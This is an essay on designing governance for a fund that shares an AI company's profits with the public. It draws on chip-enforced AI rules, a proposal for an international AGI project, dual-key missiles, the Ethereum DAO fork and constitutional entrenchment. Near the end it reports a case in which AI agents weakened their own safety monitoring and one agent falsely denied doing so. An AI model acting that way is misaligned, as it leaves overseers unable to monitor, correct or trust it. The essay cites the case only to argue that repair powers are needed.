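Sceptics can cite Chad and OpenAI in 2023 to argue that boards fail because others hold the real power. Those others were Chad's government, which controlled the oil and could count on parliament, and OpenAI's employees, who could leave, along with an investor ready to hire them. In both cases, the formal decision-makers lost their powers when they tried to use them against someone stronger.

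OpenAI's restructuring is harder to explain this way. The company had the money, the staff and its investors' support, yet it gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The two attorneys general had no computers or engineers, but they could have challenged the restructuring in court, and OpenAI needed one that would survive such a challenge. A formal power can hold against a rich opponent when that opponent needs the cooperation of whoever enforces the power.

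Defenders of boards make a more modest claim, that a board forces whoever made the promise to break it slowly and in public. The delay could be valuable even if the company wins in the end. If the fund owes the public $10 billion a year and its charter makes any cut take two years, the public still receives $20 billion, provided the payments continue during the dispute. At OpenAI the whole reversal took five days, which was too short a delay to protect anyone.

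Publicity is less dependable. Chad's parliament changed the law openly, despite protests from campaigners and the World Bank, and the government still got most of what it wanted. Public anger discourages a government or company from breaking a promise when it still needs something from the people who are angry, such as business, licences or loans. An AI company might need all of these in its early years but fewer once its systems earn money with little outside help.

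That suggests giving seats to parties whose cooperation the company will keep needing. Its engineers are an obvious choice, since OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much power they had when they threatened to leave. But employees often own shares, which would be worth more if the company paid less to the public. A judge or a trade union has less to gain from reducing that payment, but also less power to prevent it. The fund could bar employees on its board from owning shares, but not the hundreds of colleagues whose threat to resign would give those board members their power.

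## How custody can be shared between countries

Chad's parliament rewrote the law that the oversight college was supposed to apply, and any national legislature could likewise rewrite the law governing a fund whose nine keyholders all live in its jurisdiction. The keys can instead be divided among countries so that no single parliament or police force controls a quorum of them. In an international version of the fund, nine governments would each hold a key, and the payments would go to people in all nine countries.

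However, governments are unusual keyholders because they can pass laws, seize machines on their own territory and make threats against one another that go well beyond how they will vote.

### A veto for each major power

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes in detail how rival states could share control over the rules that AI chips enforce, such as a ban on training very powerful models without safety tests. A few major states or blocs act as "approvers", and each chip's guarantee processor accepts new rules only if all of them have signed. The rules expire after perhaps three months, and the chip then locks unless it has newer rules or a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, has extended the old ones.

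Aarne and Petrie focus on this design because they doubt that a major power would join a system in which others could outvote it. A coalition might slow down the type of chip that one country mainly uses, or force the leading country to share its technology. A state is safe from such changes only if it can block them on its own.

In a six-of-nine system, a state needs four votes to have a veto, so at most two states could have one. Raising the threshold to seven would let three states each have a veto with three votes, but they would then hold all nine votes. Once several powers insist on a veto, requiring all their signatures is simpler. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could hold one key together, which would give them a reason to join.

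When a decision requires unanimity, the approver who worries least about a risk decides whether anyone acts on it. The larger the group, the less worried that approver is likely to be. In the fund, the government least troubled by the affiliate with the missing $60 billion would decide whether to close the loophole. That could well be the company's home government, which might be taxing the money that the public doesn't receive.

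States might still accept a supermajority vote if they feared a concentration of power and did not know which of them would end up with it. They are easier to persuade early, before one country has a clear lead.

Expiring rules also give approvers a way to coerce each other. If an extension needed every signature, one approver could threaten to let all the chips lock unless the others made concessions. If a majority could extend the rules, no single state could make this threat, but two of three approvers could still use it against the third. Letting any one approver extend the rules would remove the threat but make secret extensions possible again.

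Aarne and Petrie also consider deliberately keeping the threat, because AI development could affect the whole world and arguably needs the consent of all the major powers. This reasoning does not apply to the fund, because a lockout there would suit the company.

A veto is most dangerous when the state holding it has already escaped the rules. Suppose one approver finds a flaw that lets it switch off the restrictions on its own chips. The others write a repair, but it needs the cheating state's signature. Until that state signs, only its rivals are bound by the rules. If it could also block extensions, it could let their chips lock while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this might make key states refuse to join.

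A state can get a smaller advantage just by installing an update late. A chip with rollback protection cannot return to old rules, so a state could wait until its rivals had installed the update and then, for a few weeks, be the only one still able to do what it forbids.

### When defection pays

A state that can't change the rules may still decide to break them. Aarne and Petrie model two powers that have agreed to develop AI cautiously. Cooperation is worth 1 to each of them. If either defects, a race begins. *P*(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a major war or loss of control over AI. Otherwise one side wins, which is worth *U*(*W*) to it, and the first to defect has a chance *P*(*W*|*D*) of being the winner. The model gives both catastrophe and defeat a value of 0. Neither side gains by defecting first as long as

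*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W*|*D*) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Since 1.5 × 0.9 is 1.35, defection is worthwhile only if the defector's chance of winning exceeds 1/1.35, or about 0.74. They think quick detection would keep the chance below that threshold, because the other side could respond before the defector had built much of a lead.

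They also give a level of danger above which a state never gains by defecting, however good its odds of winning. They put this threshold at 1/*U*(*W*), but the formula gives 1 − 1/*U*(*W*). The two are equal when winning is worth 2, but when it is worth 4, the threshold should be 75% rather than 25%. In that case, at a 30% risk of catastrophe, a state with even odds of winning would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4 from defecting, compared with 1 from cooperating. It would therefore defect even though the risk is above their threshold. The error does not affect the figure of 0.74.

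The inputs are less certain than the algebra. Aarne and Petrie base the 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They use a higher figure because a race would be more dangerous than a coordinated effort and because they also count lesser catastrophes, such as a great-power war. But a government will act on its own leaders' estimate. If those leaders saw no risk of catastrophe, the limit would fall from 0.74 to 0.67.

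Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes cooperation look safer than it is. A state would probably rather lose to a rival than lose everything in a nuclear war. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit would be 0.68.

Suspicion is also a problem, because a state can rely on the condition only if it is sure that its rival will cooperate. Suppose the first to defect has a 70% chance of winning. Defecting first is then worth 0.945, slightly less than cooperating. But being second is worth only 0.405, and if both defect at once, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.675. A state should therefore defect if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to defect is more than about 17%.

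Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements under which states only prove what their chips are doing would probably be more stable than agreements that the chips themselves enforce. A state that catches its rival cheating can respond immediately if it has only agreed to provide proof, whereas under chip enforcement it must first find a way to free its own chips from the restrictions. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where a few hours of cheating could be decisive. An AI enforcer has the same weakness as chip enforcement if the countries relying on it have given up other ways of collecting their share, such as taxing the company themselves.

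The value of winning may also be higher when the agreement is about money. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.5, partly because states may care much more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. If states instead valued resources in proportion to their amount, winning would be worth between 2 and 10, depending on the share they expected from cooperating. At 10, a state would defect if its chance of winning were above 11%.

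A promiser who owes only a tenth of its profits has less to gain by defecting, because keeping everything is worth 1.11 times as much as paying. But the model assumes that a failed defector is left with nothing. If a failed defector only has to pay what it owed, the promiser loses nothing by trying.

### An international project with nine founders

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes that the United States and its allies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because they are essential to making advanced chips. Members would agree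 not to train the most advanced models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the technical work. The plan also includes profit-sharing.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a plan called "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The plan would give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leave the rest to the United States. Forethought says the work is unfinished and does not plan to continue it, so errors in the details are weak evidence against the general idea.

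The United States would receive 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Countries would have votes in proportion to their equity, but companies would have no votes. The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone.

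Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's summary adds that two-thirds of the founders must agree, which means six of the nine. The governance section of its draft treaty leaves this second condition out, and the omission could matter a great deal. The American share of the votes depends on which equity counts:

| Equity that counts towards the vote | US share of votes |
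|---|---|
| All of it | 52% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' 67% | 77.6% |

The second case would arise if companies bought all the equity for sale and the project ignored non-voting equity when counting votes. It could also arise on the first day, before anyone had bought equity. The third would arise if the 10% for countries in good standing carried a right to profits but no votes. In either case, the United States would have more than two-thirds of the votes and could amend the treaty alone. Under the summary's rule, it would still need five other founders to do so.

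Under the original Intelsat's rules, the United States could not make important decisions alone, however large its share of the votes. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5% from other members. For some of these decisions, the additional requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, which was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. European members could therefore delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

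Intelsat's founders had agreed to renegotiate later, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40%. This is an encouraging case of a dominant country accepting less power, as it had said it would. Forethought's draft copies the approach by requiring permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner.

But the United States still needed other countries in 1973, if only because satellites are of little use without ground stations abroad. Forethought argues that America depends on its allies even more for AI than it did for satellites. That dependence is a good reason to expect fair terms before AGI exists, but AGI might remove much of it by the time the permanent terms are due.

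The plan's rule for the weights closely resembles the six-of-nine fund. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This is meant to stop the United States from taking the finished system for itself. But six other founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, even though it would have 52% of the votes. Requiring the consent of the United States and five other founders would fix this without letting the United States act alone.

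Neither version protects weights that are already in use, and half of the project's computers would be in the United States.

The 10% for countries in good standing is also a promise to share AI wealth, and many of the countries receiving it would have no say in whether it continued. Members would decide whether a non-member had lost its good standing, and this would count as a major decision. If the United States had two-thirds of the votes and there were no founders' condition, it could by itself stop payments to any non-member.

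### Two keys for one missile

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States kept Thor nuclear missiles at air bases in eastern England under an arrangement known as dual key. British crews operated the missiles, and American officers had custody of the warheads. A British officer had to turn one key to launch a missile, and an American officer had to turn another to arm it. Each government could veto a nuclear launch, because no third party could outvote it and no other procedure could replace its key.

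This arrangement suited missiles because a refusal meant they were not launched. In the fund, it would suit changes to the enforcer but not the approval of each payment, because either government could then block any payment.

The American officers were on British soil, and Britain could probably have taken their keys by force. Doing so would have damaged its most important alliance, and that prospect was likely a better safeguard than the lock. When American cruise missiles came to Britain in the 1980s, Britain had no key. It relied on an understanding that the two governments would decide together whether to use the missiles.

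### The frozen assets at Euroclear

Hungary's veto over the freeze on Russia's central bank assets was not backed by a physical key, and Hungary lost it in December 2025, when the EU stopped requiring all 27 governments to agree to renew the freeze. Cook (2025), in *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets*, reported that the change was meant to prevent vetoes by Hungary and Slovakia.

Ending the freeze now takes at least 15 governments, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets* (2025), and the EU treaties require them to represent 65% of the population. Under the Council of the European Union's regulation, Russia must first stop the war, pay Ukraine enough in reparations for reconstruction, and no longer pose a serious economic risk to the EU through its actions in the war. The European Commission, which has no vote, must then propose the change before the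 governments can vote on it. The assets will stay frozen even if the EU's ordinary sanctions on Russia end, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

Global Sanctions reports that Russia's central bank has challenged the switch in court, arguing that the treaties required a unanimous decision. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) also contends that the Council exceeded its authority, because it used an economic power for what was mainly foreign policy. The economist Daniel Gros, in *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* (2025), called the change a decisive weakening of national vetoes over EU foreign policy.

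Hungary's veto applied to one legal procedure, and the other governments found another. They could not have done this if the freeze had depended on a machine that needed Hungary's key every six months. Hungary could then have released the money by refusing to sign. A country that joins the fund in return for a veto should find out whether its partners could bypass it, and the partners should find out what would happen if the country used it.

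Belgium had no special vote, but it influenced the outcome more than Hungary did. Euroclear, a Brussels company, holds most of the frozen Russian assets, about €185 billion. The Commission wanted to use cash linked to the assets to help Ukraine. Belgium feared that Russia would sue and that Belgium would have to pay, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda* (2026). On 18 December 2025, Belgium persuaded the other governments to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead.

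The argument resumed in August 2026, when Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked the EU to reconsider using the assets. The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026) reported that one idea under discussion was to move them from Euroclear to a new EU body. This might have protected Belgium from lawsuits, but would also have reduced its control over the money. Belgian officials insisted that any plan cover all of Euroclear's and Belgium's liabilities.

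In October the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, told parliament he was certain the Commission would not propose using Russia's frozen assets (The Brussels Times, *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate*, 2026). In November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that bringing the assets into talks on the EU's next long-term budget would make those talks impossible, and the Commission proposed another €45 billion loan (Shandra, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, 2026). The assets remain frozen, and Ukraine is still getting loans instead. The Commission's first review of the freeze is due by 31 December 2026.

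Russia kept reserves in a foreign institution, and the governments with authority over that institution blocked their return. Most Europeans would say Russia's invasion justified this. But a government deciding where to keep the fund's money or machines would have to consider that the host might one day find a justification for seizing them too.

### What territory adds to a key

A host country can stop the enforcer's payment orders without using any of the nine keys. It can cut the power to the enforcer's machines, arrest the people who maintain them, or order a bank to ignore the enforcer's instructions. If the cryptography and the protected hardware work as intended, though, it cannot make the enforcer sign a false order.

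The fund could reduce this risk by running copies of the enforcer in three countries and having the bank pay when any two copies agree. No single host country could then stop or fake the payments. Two host countries working together could stop them, and could fake them if they also broke into the hardware. The bank would still be in one country, so the fund would need accounts in several countries.

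Forethought's plan is meant to limit the power of the host, the United States, by placing half of the project's computers in other countries and giving the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches. If the United States seized the computers on its territory, its partners could switch off the half abroad, which would slow the United States down but leave it with the computers it had seized. A kill switch for the American half would have to be inside the chips, because the United States could disconnect anything outside them.

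It is also unclear whether one leader could use the switches alone. If so, any one of the nine founders could stop the project. At the one-in-ten odds used earlier for keyholders, there is a 61% chance that at least one founder would misuse the switch. That risk may be acceptable for stopping a dangerous AI, but it would be reckless for a system that makes payments people live on.

Partner countries have power because they supply chips and the machines that make them. Forethought suggests that they could refuse to sell either to the United States, or threaten to sell to China instead. It concedes that such threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that they might lose all influence once someone else has it.

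Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could deliberately divide chip production so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone, and note that no country has the whole supply chain even now. Such a division would also make it harder to leave an agreement by manufacturing chips without guarantee processors. But withholding chips works slowly because the machines a country already has will keep running, so the threat is strongest while that country is still building.

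Rival countries must also trust the hardware. For two rival blocs, Aarne and Petrie propose passing everything through two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Nested protective casings could shield the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie hope this would raise the extra cost of security from about 5% of a chip's price to only about 10%. Neither bloc could then use a hidden flaw in its own processor to change what the device does, but either could lock the device by having its processor give a wrong output. In the fund, this would remove the manufacturer's power to alter the enforcer but give each bloc the power to stop it.

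None of these measures reaches profits that never leave the company's home country. If that country's government forbade the company to pay, the enforcer would have nothing to collect, even if the other eight keyholders approved a change. Those keyholders would do better to collect part of the public's share from the company's customers in their own countries, before the money reached the home country, much as the London account did with Chad's oil revenue. This would help the fund for as long as the company earned much of its money abroad.

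## How to limit what even a full quorum can do

Six of the nine keyholders can rewrite the enforcer, whether they are private citizens or governments. The fund's founders could program the machines to reject certain changes no matter how many keyholders sign them, or to make those changes slow and difficult.

### Delays with public notice

The mildest limit is a compulsory wait. The machines publish a signed change at once but do not apply it for, say, 90 days. If six keyholders sign a change that cuts the rate from a tenth to a hundredth, the public has 90 days to protest, go to court or find out whether anyone bribed the keyholders. During that time, the public also receives about another $2.5 billion at the old rate.

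The wait has to start when the machines publish the change. If it started at signing, six keyholders could sign in secret, let the 90 days pass and put the change into effect without warning. The same wait must apply to changes to the waiting period itself, because otherwise the six could shorten it to a day and make the cut a day later.

Advance notice helps only if someone can use the time to respond. Some constitutions require a parliament to approve an amendment twice, with an election in between, so that voters can remove the people who proposed it. The fund could likewise require a second vote on any cut, held after the next round of board appointments. If three of the nine seats came up every year and someone other than the company filled them, a coalition of exactly six would succeed only if it kept all its seats or newcomers agreed to sign in place of any members it lost.

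Delays also hold up repairs, and publishing a repair tells potential thieves where the flaw is.

### Higher thresholds for core terms

The founders will find it hard to list the terms that are important enough to require eight signatures. If they list only the percentage, six keyholders can leave it at a tenth and still change the payment by redefining profit. The list therefore also has to include the definition of profit, the recipients, the payment dates, the signers and the list itself, which leaves little for six signatures to decide.

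Requiring a second body's approval can partly substitute for a higher threshold. In *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, Tsebelis (2025) found that 89% of democracies where a single body approves constitutional amendments require at least a two-thirds majority, compared with only 52% of those where three bodies must agree. The fund could likewise keep its threshold at six signatures and require an assembly of recipients to approve any cut. That would probably be safer than raising the threshold to eight, which would be impossible to meet if two keys were lost.

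### Payments that may rise but not fall

A one-way rule, or ratchet, permits changes in only one direction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a ratchet for AI chips that would allow their rules only to become more permissive. Owners would then not have to fear an update that made their chips report to some authority. The simplest way to build this is to make every update optional, so that owners install only those that give them more freedom, but they can then also decline an update that closes a security hole.

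Aarne and Petrie think such a ratchet might suit the aftermath of a serious AI accident. Governments could begin by banning all large computations on the new chips, then add exceptions as they learned what was safe. But better algorithms might make computations below the original limit dangerous, and the ratchet would prevent anyone from lowering the limit.

The fund needs a ratchet that lets payments to the public rise but not fall. The founders would have to decide what the ratchet should measure.

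Suppose the rule is set in dollars, and the fund may never pay less than it did the year before. At 3% inflation, $10 billion will buy in thirty years only what $4.1 billion buys today, and the rule would not prevent that loss. Linking the payment to prices would, but it would make bad years worse. If the company's profits fell from $100 billion to $30 billion, a $10 billion payment would take a third of them. If they fell to $8 billion, the company would owe more than it had earned.

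A ratchet on the percentage avoids both problems, because a tenth of profits rises and falls with the profits. It fails if the keyholders can redefine profit, so the machines would have to test new definitions too. The machines could apply the old and new definitions to last year's accounts and reject the new one if it would have paid less.

Keyholders who knew the company's plans could get around that test. Suppose the company earned $95 billion from subscriptions last year and $5 billion from drugs that its models designed. Six keyholders propose to raise the public's share from 10% to 11% and stop counting drugs. On last year's accounts the new rules pay $10.45 billion instead of $10 billion, so they pass. Five years later the drugs earn $205 billion and subscriptions still earn $95 billion. The old rules would have paid $30 billion, but the new ones still pay $10.45 billion.

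A stricter ratchet would keep every old formula and make the company pay whichever gave the largest sum each year. The public would then get its $30 billion. But a mistake in the public's favour would also become permanent. If one formula counted the same revenue twice, the company would have to keep paying the excess. The company would probably also refuse generous terms it might otherwise accept, such as paying 12% for a few good years, because the ratchet would make them permanent.

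No version of the ratchet protects the public against a shrinking base. If the company moves its business to an affiliate, or loses its customers to a rival that never promised anything, the public's tenth will be worth very little. The ratchet lets the keyholders extend the formula to the affiliate but doesn't require them to, and it gives them no claim on the rival.

### A baseline that no update can remove

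The founders could instead guarantee that some computation is always allowed. Under the chip proposal, a device whose rules had expired would fall back on a permanent "baseline ruleset" instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. Any sufficiently small computation would always remain legal, so nobody could use the system to suppress every small AI model. States might also be more willing to accept being outvoted if the baseline were the worst possible outcome, though probably not if it kept them out of advanced AI research indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

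The fund's baseline might pay the public 5% of profits whenever the current rules expired. Four keyholders who refused to renew the enforcer could then halve the payments but not end them. This is a large improvement for a fund that needs a renewal rule.

The right baseline is hard to choose. Petrie and Aarne warn that a generous one leaves little for later rules to govern, while a minimal one is almost the same as having none. A baseline of 0.1%, for example, would barely matter to a company that wanted the payments to stop.

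The baseline should also have as few ways to fail as possible, because it would be hard to repair. A fixed percentage of the company's audited revenue would be crude, but it would not need an AI to interpret it.

### Rules about future rules

A ratchet and a baseline both limit what later rules may contain. Machines can enforce such limits when they are precise, such as "the share may not fall below 10%". The founders would also like to prohibit unfair changes, but unfairness is much harder to define precisely. Aarne and Petrie face the same problem with chips and know of no precise technical statement that would reliably stop future rules from favouring or harming particular states.

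Suppose the founders ban any change that disadvantages poor recipients. Six keyholders then require everyone to renew their claim in person each year at an office in the capital, supposedly to prevent fraud. The rule doesn't mention income, and the fund still pays out a tenth of profits. But people who can't afford the journey lose their payments, and the rest share the money. To recognise the rule as unfair, a machine would have to predict its effects and perhaps judge why the keyholders wanted it. Courts do this, but slowly and with frequent disagreement. The enforcer might manage it too, but if six keyholders could retrain it, they could also change its judgement.

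A more flexible approach is to let the keyholders add restrictions as they learn which ones they need. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk about the same kind of chip, proposed letting a quorum change the quorum. One country or a small group could then start the system and later admit others without making new chips. Updates should also be able to permanently narrow what later policies may do, so that the authorities could credibly promise never to restrict certain uses.

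Dalrymple would set some limits from the start that the authorities could not change. They could stop particular computations under policies they had disclosed, but no update could make the chip secretly read or tamper with its owner's data. Within those limits, policies could change as often as every ten minutes, in case of an AI emergency.

The fund could use permanent narrowing to protect itself against its future boards. Its first nine keyholders, if they were trustworthy, could rule out any share below a tenth before they handed over their seats. A later board that answered to the company could not undo this with any number of signatures.

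Permanent narrowing is just as binding when keyholders misuse it. Six keyholders working for the company could rule that the affiliate's profits never count, and no honest board could reverse the ruling. A permanent restriction should therefore need more signatures and a longer delay than an ordinary change. The keyholders could also let each restriction lapse after twenty years, which would weaken the promise but limit the damage from a bad restriction.

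### Destroying the keys

The most drastic option is for the keyholders to destroy their keys once the enforcer works, which would leave nobody to bribe or threaten. Under the six-of-nine rule, destroying four keys makes a quorum impossible, so the public only has to trust that four of the nine keyholders destroyed theirs. But no keyholder can prove that no copy survives.

A better method is a final update that deletes the list of signers. The machines then reject every later change, so a hidden copy of a key is useless. Outsiders can use attestation to check that the machines are running this version, though they would still have to trust the manufacturer.

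The enforcer would also have to keep working after its machines wear out. Someone must then approve new ones and transfer the key that signs payment orders, and whoever can do that has custody. If nobody can, the payments will stop when the hardware fails. They could stop sooner if researchers broke the enforcer's signature scheme, because the enforcer could not switch to another and a careful bank would stop accepting its orders.

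### What happens to unamendable constitutions

Some national constitutions contain clauses that no majority may amend. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 bars amendments to its protection of human dignity and to the country's federal structure. This ban has lasted, although under its own terms the Basic Law will cease to apply if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

Honduras was less successful. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and barred any amendment of that limit. In 2015 the Supreme Court, which had the power to interpret the constitution, set the limit aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017. A retrained enforcer could similarly reinterpret a definition of profit without changing its wording.

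There is more evidence about clauses that are merely hard to amend, and scholars disagree about it. Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, studied 790 past and present constitutions and found no statistically significant link between the amendment rule and how often countries amended. A country's "amendment culture", measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution, was a better predictor. According to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, this measure makes American culture look completely rigid, because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation.

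Past behaviour is an indirect measure of attitudes, and it may partly reflect the amendment rule itself, because countries often keep that rule when they replace their constitution. Tarabar and Young's *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* used separate indices of national culture for 54 countries and found more amendments in cultures that were more individualistic and more comfortable with uncertainty. This gives the cultural explanation some independent support.

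Tsebelis replies that earlier studies measured the rules badly, treated trivial and fundamental amendments alike, and looked for the wrong pattern. A strict rule should keep amendments rare, but a lenient one allows frequent amendments without causing them. India and Spain both have fairly flexible rules, yet India has amended its constitution more than 100 times and Spain only a handful. Across 103 democracies, Tsebelis found that stricter rules led to fewer or less important amendments, as expected. The choice of measure matters, since Tsebelis's index of strictness barely correlates with Ginsburg and Melton's (0.09).

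Tsebelis's argument seems stronger, and it is encouraging for the fund, which mainly needs to know whether a strict rule can prevent change. But the 103 countries are all democracies, where governments usually obey the constitution. A count of amendments would also miss a ruling like the one in Honduras, which left the constitution's text unchanged.

### The Ethereum fork of 2016

The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, was the best-known attempt to put money under rules that nobody could change. DuPont (2017), in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, recounts that thousands of people paid in about 12 million ether in the spring of 2016. This was about 14% of all ether and was worth about $250 million. The investors were to vote on which projects to finance. The program was only about 900 lines long, and no keyholder could alter it.

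A flaw that became public in June let an attacker request a withdrawal, then request the same money again before the program updated the balance. Slock.it, the company behind the design, was preparing a corrected version but could not install it without a vote of the investors, which would follow a proposed two-week review. On 17 June, four days after Slock.it announced the update, someone used the flaw to take almost 3.7 million ether.

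A built-in delay kept the thief from spending the stolen ether. On the day of the attack, Buterin (2016) explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the ether had gone into an offshoot of The DAO that could not release it for about 27 days. Ethereum's developers also persuaded the main exchanges to halt trading, though some resisted at first.

The developers' first plan was a temporary freeze. Ethereum's ledger then depended on miners, operators whose computers added new blocks of transactions. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, described software that would let a majority of miners block payments from The DAO and its offshoots to all but a few approved accounts. The freeze would not reverse any transaction, and the miners could lift it at any time. CriptoNoticias reported that most of the community accepted the freeze, but that its code would have exposed the network to attack.

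That left a hard fork, a change to the network's rules. The new software made one exception to the principle that only an account's owner can move its ether. At block 1,920,000 it would transfer everything in The DAO and its offshoots to a recovery program, from which investors could reclaim one ether for every 100 of their tokens. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that no single body could make this decision, including the Ethereum Foundation, which employed many of the developers. The foundation therefore let ether holders vote, in proportion to their holdings, on whether its software would adopt the fork by default. The vote favoured the fork, but turnout was about 5%.

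The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the fork had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners were using the new rules. Nobody had obtained the thief's key or changed The DAO's program. Operators could reject the fork by changing a setting, but DuPont emphasises the political weight that Buterin and the foundation put behind it.

A minority kept the old ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic. Its declaration of independence promised a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned it on both ledgers, and the thief kept the stolen ether on the old one. Six days after the fork, Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the foundation was putting its resources into the new ledger.

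The Ethereum community has been much less willing to intervene since then. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a program that hundreds of digital wallets depended on, making more than 500,000 ether inaccessible. A proposal to release it failed the following year. The frozen wallets held about half a percent of all ether, compared with The DAO's 14%, which meant that far fewer people stood to gain from a rescue. The Defiant reported that in a 2019 poll about a hypothetical theft, 63% of almost 14,600 respondents said such an intervention was never acceptable.

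### The group outside the keys

The DAO's rules held only as long as the people running the network recognised them. Every enforcer depends in the same way on people and institutions outside it, because its decisions have no effect without their cooperation. The fund depends on the company that deposits the money, the bank that follows the payment orders, and the courts and parliament that can overrule either of them.

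This group doesn't need the nine keys. The company and the bank could agree to recognise a new enforcer that pays a hundredth, and a friendly parliament could make the switch legal.

Ethereum's outer group contained thousands of people, who argued in public for a month. The fund's outer group might consist of one company, one bank and a few officials. Its founders could enlarge the group by using several banks in different countries and by giving recipients a right to sue. A larger group is harder to assemble for a bad purpose, but it is also harder to assemble for a good one, such as replacing an enforcer that has gone wrong and can't be altered.

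### Why someone must be able to make repairs

An AI enforcer may well go wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

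If the fund had destroyed its keys, it could only let the fraud continue or ask the company and the bank to stop obeying the enforcer. The second option would give the company an excuse to install an enforcer it preferred.

The fund therefore has to leave somebody the power to intervene, but it can divide that power. Ethereum's developers made such a division when they proposed a freeze that miners could lift before they proposed moving anyone's money. The fund could separate pausing, repairing and rewriting along these lines:

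| Power | What it allows | Signatures | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold payments in a locked account for up to three weeks | 3 of 9 | None |
| Repair | Install a version that passes the ratchet's tests | 6 of 9 | Two weeks |
| Rewrite | Make any other change, down to the baseline | 8 of 9, plus an assembly of recipients | One year |

Pausing payments takes only three signatures because the keyholders may need to act quickly to stop a thief from emptying the account. If each keyholder independently has a one-in-ten chance of losing their key, the chance that fewer than three can still sign is about 0.0003%. With the same odds of each keyholder being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is 5.3%, but they could only delay the payments. The company must keep depositing the public's share during a pause, because otherwise it would have a reason to arrange one. The pause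 lasts a week longer than the delay for repairs, so the keyholders can stop the payments, publish a correction and install it before they resume.

The machines must test whether an update is a repair, because the company would call every cut in payments a repair. They can use the ratchet's comparison of old and new rules on the same accounts, though a clever redefinition of profit could still pass. The comparison would also misclassify some honest corrections. If the enforcer had been counting the same revenue twice, fixing the error would lower the payments, so the machines would classify the fix as a rewrite. The company would then need eight signatures, the recipients' approval and a year's wait to stop overpaying. If each key again has a one-in-ten chance of being lost, there is a 22.5% chance that too few keys would remain to approve the fix.
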